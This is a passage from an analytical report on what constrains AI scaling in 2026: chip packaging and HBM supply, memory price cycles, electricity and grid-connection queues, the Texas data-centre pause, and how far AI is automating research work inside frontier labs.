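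AI developers' revenue has also grown fast. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $6 billion in February 2026 alone. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that this revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. At these rates, the two companies together would earn less than a fifth of what the four cloud companies planned to invest, though the cloud companies have many other customers.

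### Where the limit sits

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production. Smartphones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the remainder. Because packaging and HBM go almost entirely into AI chips, these designers had few other buyers to outbid for them.

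A designer can get more of a component if manufacturers make more of it or if other buyers get less:

growth in AI's supply = growth in total production × growth in AI's share

AI's share of supply cannot exceed 100 per cent, which limits how much AI can gain from outbidding other buyers. The table gives this limit for several components. The last two rows, from Chiam and colleagues, cover TSMC's 3-nanometre production process, to which most AI chips are moving in 2026. These rows also include the processors and networking chips in AI servers.

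| Component | AI's share of supply | Most that AI's supply could grow without new production |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and HBM, 2025 | 90% | 1.1 times |
| All advanced logic, 2025 | 12% | 8.3 times |
| 3-nanometre logic, 2026 | just under 60% | 1.7 times |
| 3-nanometre logic, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 1.2 times |

An 8.3-fold margin would last only about three years if AI's use of logic wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) doubled each year. The margin at 3 nanometres is shrinking faster because so many AI chips are moving to that process. If the forecast for 2027 is right, AI's supply of these wafers will grow little faster than TSMC's production after that year. Chip designers can postpone this by moving to the next process, where they will again compete with phone makers for a limited supply.

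AI companies have been able to outbid phone makers because TSMC earns more from AI chips, which are larger and need more complex packaging. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers intended for smartphones in 2026 would be enough to make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. But the extra wafers would be useful only if there were also enough packaging and memory for those chips.

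#### How quickly each limit can move

Packaging shows that a shortage can ease within a couple of years. At the end of 2023, TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month with the method that AI chips need. By the end of 2025 it could package 65,000 to 75,000, almost five times as many. Chiam and colleagues add that TSMC has no reason to expand packaging beyond what its supply of logic wafers requires. TSMC said in October 2026 that demand for packaging was still strong.

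Expanding logic production takes longer because TSMC has to build new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, before it can install machines. Although the AI boom began in late 2022, TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* gives a 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, up from about $41 billion in 2025.

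TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call. They include an additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, which TSMC plans to open in the first half of 2028. Production at its second Arizona factory should start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. These dates fit Chiam and colleagues' March 2026 forecast that TSMC would be unable to meet demand fully for about two years.

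TSMC has reason to be cautious, since it would be left with the factories if demand fell. Tom's Hardware quotes Wei as saying he was, when TSMC planned its spending for 2026, "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

### The memory shortage as a delayed balancing loop

High memory prices lead manufacturers to build factories, but the new supply arrives years later. Their supply today therefore depends on decisions they made during the last slump.

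That slump came in 2023, when Micron lost over $15 million a day in one quarter (TheLostSwede, *Micron Technology, Inc. Reports Results for the Third Quarter of Fiscal 2023*). Losses make memory companies cautious, according to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026). After the downturn of 2018 and 2019, for example, they mostly upgraded existing factories instead of building new ones, even when the pandemic raised demand. *The Chip Insider®* (Hutcheson, 2025) calls the present shortage in some ways a "classic reversal" after the glut of 2023.

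#### The price jump

AI raised demand for memory because designers sold more chips and each chip carried more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the earlier H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of storage, so every increase in HBM production removes a larger amount of ordinary memory from the market. US export controls briefly helped American chip designers by freeing up HBM that Chinese companies had bought in large amounts in 2024 and could no longer buy, but this was a one-time gain in supply.

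Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce. Its *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90 to 95 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. Together these increases would nearly triple the price in six months. The DRAM industry's quarterly revenue grew from $53.6 billion at the end of 2025 to over $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a TrendForce figure reported in MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*.

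Much of the extra capital spending on AI may therefore pay for higher memory prices. TrendForce expects memory to make up 47 per cent of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, but their spending on everything other than memory would fall from $53 to $48, or by about 9 per cent. These shares come from an August forecast, and the 2027 share may turn out lower because TrendForce cut its forecast for memory revenue in November. Still, when prices are rising, capital spending can grow much faster than computing power.

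#### What high prices can do quickly

Manufacturers can add some supply before new factories open. They have switched production lines from flash memory, used for storage, to DRAM. They can also upgrade a line to make smaller memory cells. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's newest process yields about 70 per cent more memory capacity per wafer than one from two generations earlier. But such gains are getting harder. The capacity that fits on a given area of DRAM has only doubled in the past decade, compared with a roughly hundredfold increase per decade when progress was fastest.

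High prices also reduce demand for phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 per cent fall in sales of consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80 per cent of the HBM that AI needed in 2026. But HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as the memory in these devices, so the freed production lines could make only roughly a quarter of the HBM needed. Chiam and colleagues expected sales to fall by only 10 to 15 per cent.

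In early 2026, high prices for ordinary DRAM weakened the incentive to make HBM. Manufacturers had agreed HBM prices in advance, so ordinary DRAM became at least as profitable. Customers who wanted more HBM would have had to offer higher prices in the next round of contracts.

Chip designers can also use less memory per chip. SK hynix said in October 2026 that some customers were choosing HBM with fewer layers so they could build more AI chips from a limited supply, according to a Chinese report on its earnings call (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Each of these chips has less memory unless the individual layers hold more.

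#### How long the shortage might last

*Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* (Maruccia) relays a Nikkei Asia report that most new memory factories will not open until 2027 or 2028. Analysts cited in the article expect supply to meet only about 60 per cent of demand for HBM at the end of 2027. The article also says output would have to grow by 12 per cent a year to close the gap, while the research firm Counterpoint expects 7.5 per cent. Over two years, that difference would leave supply only about 8 per cent short, far less than the 40 per cent shortfall expected for HBM. The two estimates probably cover different parts of the memory market, and the shortage of HBM may be much worse than the shortage of memory in general.

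SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because advanced memory is difficult to make and factories take a long time to build. On its earnings call, the company said customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. It expected industry-wide DRAM sales to grow by about 25 per cent in 2027. If HBM supply grew at that rate, it would take about three years to double, so meeting even current demand would take at least that long. A shortage until about 2030 is therefore plausible if all the orders reflect real needs.

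SK hynix said that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* explains that the claim includes demand still under discussion with customers. Signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of the company's production in 2027 and 2028.

### How price rations compute between research and products

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. They asked every small cloud provider they knew for spare capacity and found none. They believe Anthropic would have gained more revenue in February with more computing power.

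A company in this position loses sales when it uses chips for research. Suppose customers would pay $2 an hour for a chip, and an experiment needs 100,000 chip-hours. The experiment costs $200,000 in lost revenue, or $400,000 if the price doubles. Managers then have a reason to cancel the experiments they consider least promising. Strong sales can slow the software loop for a while, even though they help pay for more chips later.

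A company does not have to follow this incentive. If its managers expect research to earn more in the long run, they can reserve chips for experiments and use investors' money to cover the lost sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how the largest developers divide their compute among research, training and inference. Repeated estimates could show whether companies move chips from research to serving customers when supply is short.

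The leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI chips, so they can also grow by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew by about a third that year. As with logic wafers, a developer can grow faster than total supply only until it and its rivals have taken most of what others use.

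Rising prices could also provide a new test of how well labour can replace compute, since Whitfill and Wu had data only from years of falling prices. If companies now hire more people per chip, labour and compute are probably good substitutes.

### Whether the shortage will end in a glut

The first argument for a glut is the industry's history. Patel and colleagues describe four earlier memory booms, most of which turned into slumps within one or two years.

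| Boom | Why demand rose | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 1995 | Windows PCs needed about four times as much memory | New factories and better production; prices fell by over 60% |
| 2009 to 2010 | Smartphones and early cloud computing | One common type of memory lost about 46% of its price within months |
| 2017 to 2018 | Larger cloud servers | Supply grew while cloud companies used up their inventories |
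| 2020 to 2021 | Home working during the pandemic | Inflated orders, followed by the glut of 2023 |

During the pandemic, customers who feared a shortage placed two or three orders for the same need, so manufacturers could not tell how much memory they wanted. Stockpiling also makes orders differ from actual use. If a company that uses 100 units of memory a year decides to keep an extra three months' supply, it orders 125 units that year. If it uses up the extra supply the next year, it orders only 75, a fall of 40 per cent, although its use has not changed. TrendForce reported in February 2026 that buyers were stockpiling storage drives for data centres.

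In February 2026 TrendForce forecast that flash memory prices would rise by 55 to 60 per cent in a single quarter. By November it saw an oversupply and expected prices to start falling by the second quarter of 2027, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

TrendForce expects DRAM price growth to slow in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports the company's forecast that prices will rise 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026 and at most 5 per cent in each of the last two quarters of 2027. In a later forecast, prices stop rising in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, or from late 2027 in a pessimistic scenario. TrendForce's reasons include electricity shortages, tighter export controls and the possibility that Nvidia will lend less to the smaller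 cloud companies that buy its chips.

Memory manufacturers disagree with TrendForce's forecast of falling prices in early 2028. Digitec's *Trendforce*, an article from a Swiss electronics retailer, quotes Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, as saying in September that the market would be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026. Digitec points out that the forecast covers only ordinary DRAM, while the manufacturers also mean HBM. TrendForce also used newer information about customers' plans. Even so, falling prices in early 2028 would be hard to reconcile with Micron's statement. Manufacturers also benefit from predicting scarcity, because customers who expect it will accept higher prices.

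Long-term contracts are the main reason to expect a different outcome this time. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that these contracts are replacing the old pattern of boom and bust, at least for now. SK hynix's contracts usually last five years, keep prices within an agreed range and require deposits. Customers who have to pay a deposit are less likely to order the same memory twice. But manufacturers can still build too much capacity if they overestimate how fast demand will grow.

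Patel and colleagues expected this boom to be larger and longer than earlier ones, despite the history they describe. SK hynix argues that more factories will not necessarily mean much more supply, because HBM takes more production capacity per unit of storage than ordinary DRAM. These arguments are strongest for HBM. A glut of ordinary DRAM would still help AI companies, because server memory would become cheaper and manufacturers could move some of that production to HBM.

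Memory prices could also fall because the biggest buyers slow their spending, whether from a shortage of money or a deliberate slowdown in AI development. Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the trading company eToro, says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* that such a slowdown in spending would quickly affect chipmakers. Shipments would then stagnate as prices fell. If new factories had lowered prices instead, shipments would keep rising and AI companies could build more computing power for the same money.

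## Observations of electricity supply and construction

AI companies can use only as many chips as they can power. A "power shortage" can mean any of three limits: a country may generate too little electricity, it may generate enough but lack the lines and transformers to deliver it to a particular site by the time the chips arrive, or officials may refuse permission to build or connect the site. New power stations help only with the first.

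### How much electricity data centres use

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, cites IEA figures in which data centres account for less than a tenth of the growth in global electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. A worldwide shortage of generation is therefore unlikely to stop AI this decade. Regional shortages are more plausible because, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), data centres cluster in a few places.

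AI-focused data centres are growing faster than other data centres. Their electricity use rose by 50 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, or about 25 per cent growth a year. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But reasoning, video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text, and people are using them more.

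Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. In an overview for Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Nikita Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that AI in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030 if data centres' power needs keep doubling every year. The IEA's 950 terawatt-hours averages only about 108 gigawatts for all the world's data centres combined, AI or not. Capacity always exceeds average use, but that can't explain most of the gap. The IEA allows for bottlenecks, while Ostrovsky assumes that the trend continues.

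Measured by the power its computing equipment can draw, the largest AI site in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates this capacity at 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has 946 megawatts at Colossus 2, and OpenAI has 824 at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. About 80 per cent of such estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates leave out cooling. With Epoch AI's standard allowances, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts in total and Colossus 2 about 1,320.

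The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be a little over twice the present record, but it would take about a year and a half to reach, which is slower than the trend. A developer could still start a larger site and finish it by then.

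### Getting power to a site

Developers can usually build a data centre faster than a utility can supply it with power. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less to build, counting from the start of construction and excluding any earlier wait for permits or a grid connection. Kauf's IEA presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), plots the delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines on a scale that runs to six years. Because developers can order equipment while they wait for a connection, these delays overlap, and the longest one determines when the site gets power.

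Data centre developers compete with other buyers for generating equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, partly because electricity demand is also growing outside data centres.

Long lead times also make utilities cautious. If a utility orders equipment four years ahead for AI demand that doubles every year, and growth then drops to 1.5-fold a year, it ends up with about three times the capacity it needs. Its other customers may have to pay for the excess. Even when a data centre is finished, its future power demand is hard to predict, because operators fill it with servers gradually and, as the IEA notes, often ask for a larger connection than they need at first.

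### Ways round the grid

AI companies can afford to pay a lot for electricity. OpenAI's Stargate programme has a budget of $500 billion for just over nine gigawatts, or roughly $55 billion per gigawatt. American electricity has cost about 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000, adjusted for inflation. At that price, the electricity to run a gigawatt site at full power for a year costs $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion, around 3 per cent of what the site cost to build. Leaving the chips idle for a year would cost much more, since they lose about 30 per cent of their value a year by the estimate used in GATE. A developer would gladly pay double for electricity that arrived a year sooner, but suppliers may not be able to deliver it.

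#### Generating power on site

The most common way round a slow grid connection is to burn natural gas at the data centre. Musk's company used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. Colossus 2 can now draw about seven times as much power.

Powering data centres with on-site gas is harder on a large scale. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of planned on-site gas power at American data centres, but satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, and the IEA estimates that it must install 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it uses. If the 15 to 27 gigawatts include the spare generators, they would support only about 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand. Developers also have to wait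 for turbines, so the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for large projects.

#### Using less at peak times

Utilities build a grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent, all of it at peak times, the American grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare. For one data centre, this cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year.

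The loss of computing would be tiny, but Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already do this if it were easy. Training needs steady power for long periods, and batteries run down after a few hours. The 76 gigawatts is also a national figure, and a full local line can still limit the power that reaches a site. Regulators can encourage flexibility by connecting customers sooner if they accept interruptions, as the IEA recommends. Texas already requires large new customers to accept being cut off in an emergency.

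#### Spreading a training run over several sites

Training a frontier model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue, while the largest American power plant can generate about seven. Epoch AI has worked out how a developer could split a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, linked by fibre-optic cable. Each would need about 830 megawatts, roughly the size of the Abilene data centre today. Splitting the run wouldn't reduce its total electricity use, but no single place would have to supply it all. However, the developer would need land, permits and a power supply for every site, and Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

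### Why connection queues overstate demand

In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by a technology executive, cites the energy regulator Ofgem as saying that data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of the increase. The applications now total nearly three times Britain's peak demand, which is about 45 gigawatts by the figures in the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

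Most developers in such a queue may be acting in good faith. A place takes years to reach the front and costs little to hold, so it makes sense for them to apply early, ask for more than they need and apply in several places. If every developer applies for three sites and intends to build one, the queue is three times as long as real demand. A longer queue gives the next developer more reason to apply early. Memory buyers who feared a shortage during the pandemic inflated their orders in the same way. Ofgem has proposed commitment fees and proof of financing, which would make it expensive to hold a place without a real project.

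The Texas queue for grid connections is larger still. By August 2026 it held requests to connect over 1,800 projects with a total demand of 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it from data centres, as Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. The state's record demand, set that July, was 91 gigawatts. In June, Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

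The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, sorted many of these requests in September for its first group study of large customers. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results:

| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Provisionally in the top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| In the second tier | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from the study | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The top tier contains only 13 per cent of the power in the table. A project left out of this tier wasn't necessarily speculative, since it may not have been ready. But even the top tier would add demand equal to almost three-quarters of Texas's record, so the state could face a serious power shortage even if every doubtful request were removed.

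Inflated queues can raise bills before anyone builds a data centre. In some regions, utilities pay power plants a reservation fee based on forecasts of future demand, and ITIF explains that projected AI demand alone can raise this fee. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale electricity prices rose by 76 per cent in the year to early 2026. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, but some observers blame flawed forecasts more than actual demand.

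### Local opposition as a balancing loop

As developers build more data centres, more people live near one or worry about their electricity bills, water and air. Some pressure officials to restrict new projects, which slows construction. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres that year and approved restrictions in all but one.

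#### The Texas pause

In November 2025 the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, called his state the epicentre of AI development. On 3 August 2026 he ordered an audit of data centres' power and water use and stopped new ones from connecting to the grid until the audit was finished. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, put its group study on hold and stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. New York had begun a year-long halt in July.

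According to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, projects with their own power supply and those outside ERCOT's territory were exempt from the pause. But on-site gas turbines need air-pollution permits, and on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. The environmental agency started issuing permits again on 16 November. The first new permit seems to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, as Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. As of 28 November, the National Law Review had found no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December, and Hinojosa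 takes office on 19 January.

The threat of losing a connection led companies to provide information. Only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier state survey about water and power, but 95 per cent of projects replied to the audit, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). By early December, only six of more than 400 had agreed to make their answers public.

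#### How much opposition could slow AI

Restrictions mainly affect projects that developers haven't started. Michael Webber, an energy expert at the University of Texas, expects everything already under construction in the state to continue, because stopping partway is difficult and expensive. Because large sites take up to two years to build, much of the effect on computing capacity would appear only in 2027 or 2028.

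About a quarter of the planned American AI build-out is in Texas, according to a CNN figure in Bickerton (2026), *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. If the country's AI capacity would otherwise double in a year, a halt in Texas that removed a quarter of that year's additions would reduce growth to 1.75-fold. If annual doubling then resumed, capacity would reach any later level a little over two months late. If states with three-quarters of the additions all stopped for a year, the delay would be about eight months. Developers would reduce these delays by moving projects elsewhere, unless they met opposition there too.

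Cancelled projects are harder to interpret than official pauses. A developer that applies for three sites but plans to build on only one will drop the other two even without local opposition, and a project that opponents block may move to a neighbouring county. The total capacity of cancelled projects can therefore greatly exceed the capacity that opposition prevents from being built.

Some responses to slow grid connections strengthen opposition to data centres. When Musk's company installed gas turbines in Memphis, reportedly without pollution controls, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. Opposition may weaken if large customers pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, as Texas now requires, or if a site brings jobs and revenue. Oracle's representatives say the Stargate site will bring Abilene 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year in revenue. But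 the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the site at about 100, and rents in Abilene have risen by nearly half.

Ostrovsky notes that states with the most data centres often had smaller electricity price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This makes prices a weaker argument against data centres than many opponents assume. However, the loop depends on what voters believe, and better evidence on prices would not address concerns about noise or water.

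### Whether power is already the binding constraint

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues judge that energy will probably not stop compute from scaling before the end of the decade, though they warn that it could slow progress.

Epoch AI's overview gives evidence for optimism about electricity supply. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, developers have several ways to work around grid limits, and American generation stagnated for decades largely because demand did too. Most of this evidence concerns what companies could do rather than what they have done. The 140-megawatt site is small by current standards, and 76 gigawatts of flexible demand is still a proposal.

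Some industry analysts already call power the binding constraint, and the delays developers now face support that view. Companies are paying for turbines and spare generators because they can't connect to the grid in time, and TrendForce cites electricity shortages as one reason to expect memory prices to stop rising. The enormous queues for grid connections are much weaker evidence because they include many projects that nobody will build.

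If power limited the whole industry more than chips did, companies would have chips they could not plug in and would eventually order fewer. In late 2026, SK hynix's customers still wanted more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as it could supply. This suggests that chips were the tighter limit overall, even though a lack of power was delaying particular sites. But customers order memory years ahead, so they may be overestimating how much power they will have. Rising rents for older chips are less informative, because a shortage of either chips or power makes chips that are already running more valuable.

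The IEA's projection of electricity use suggests that growth in AI computing power could slow considerably without stopping. It has AI-focused data centres using three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, which compounds to 5.4 times over five years. Together, the extra electricity and better efficiency would allow about 16 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2025. If computing power kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would increase about 390-fold over the same period.

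The 16-fold figure is probably too low. The same calculation for 2025 gives a doubling of computing power, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. The two figures may differ because many AI chips are in data centres that the IEA doesn't count as AI-focused. Besides electricity, the IEA cites a shortage of memory as a reason for its cautious projection, and it expects that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

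## Reports from inside the laboratories on people, speed and pauses

An AI company can hire people within months, whereas chip factories and power lines take years to build. But more staff don't always produce more good research, because a few people often decide which ideas deserve a large experiment. As AI writes more of the code, choosing experiments and checking results could become the slowest part of the software loop. AI companies have begun to publish figures on this shift, though outsiders can check few of them.

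### Growth in staff

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives growth rates from Epoch AI's staff counts alongside its own estimates.

| Company | Yearly growth in staff, Epoch AI's data | Yearly growth in staff, the post's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Anthropic | 3 times | 2.4 times |
| DeepMind | | 1.4 times |

The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI relies on company disclosures and media reports. Market research firms often give higher numbers, but they don't publish their methods.

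Spending on compute is growing faster than staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. Spending per employee therefore grows 1.3- to 1.7-fold a year, although some of that compute serves customers.

Headcount is a poor measure of research ability. Epoch AI found that sales and related work was the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so many new employees do no research. Good judgement is also harder to add than staff. Suppose 20 senior people decide which ideas get large experiments. If the company grows from 600 researchers to 1,800, each has to judge the ideas of 90 colleagues instead of 30. Unless some of the new researchers can also judge ideas well, decisions will take longer or get worse.

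### How automating one step moves the limit

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a research project takes ten days, half of them spent on coding:

| Change | Coding | Review | Choosing ideas and interpreting results | Total | Speed-up |
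|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 1 day | 4 days | 10 days | 1 |
| Coding becomes 10 times as fast | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Review also becomes 10 times as fast | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Judgement also becomes twice as fast | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Even if coding took no time, this project would only go twice as fast. Once AI has sped up coding and review, judgement takes 87 per cent of the remaining time, so doubling the speed of judgement helps more than the tenfold speedup in review did.

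The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Anthropic's AI model Claude produced more code, and that the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

Two studies of software developers fit this pattern. In a study by He and co-authors (2026), pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, rose to 2.09 times the baseline per developer. If each one takes as long to review as before, a team that used to spend 20 per cent of its time on review will need to spend 42 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Under Amdahl's law, those two figures would imply that coding makes up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. This estimate is rough, because more coding activity may not mean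 that developers finish the same job faster.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses similar reasoning to estimate research productivity from the amount of code Anthropic produces. If half of the work is not coding and nothing can replace it, faster coding can at most double the output of code. A larger increase would imply that the other work had sped up too. One reader objected that developers may use the extra code to try more product ideas without finding good ones more often. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

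#### Whether AI can take over the judgement

Anthropic has tested whether AI can choose a better next step in a research session than a human researcher. According to gentic.news's summary of the company's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, the best model's choice beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. AI thus went from matching the researchers to being clearly better at this task. But choosing the next step in an existing project is much easier than deciding which project to start.

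OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text produced by the company's coding agents as of August 2026. Agents helped more with another bottleneck, fixing failing experiments. Several teams that used to hold help sessions for this saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

A company that is short of good judgement can test more ideas and keep the ones that work, but this takes more compute. Experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of compute had also grown considerably, so AI agents may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. If so, automating the human work would make the shortage of chips more important.

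### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much AI contributes to the company's research and development. Epoch AI devised the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

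Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages, so misinterpreted records could distort the index.

The index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast it gets done. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of everyone's time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, people still spend time supervising those tasks, and AI also speeds up some work it doesn't lead.

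People can inspect only a tiny part of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One of the company's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. If safety required people to read many more, supervision could become a bottleneck, as code review did.

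#### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition and made the measurements itself.

Agents at OpenAI still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so tasks of several days may need even more help. The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may include much of the hardest research.

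By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. This total includes failed attempts, and several agents may work on the same problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The typical researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and Epoch AI found that such spending had recently been doubling about every month. Rising spending shows that researchers expect the agents to be useful, but it can also come from giving the same agents less valuable work.

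An outside test found clear limits to AI's ability to do whole jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which six models attempted real tasks from its work. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard expected of an employee.

### What staff say about their productivity

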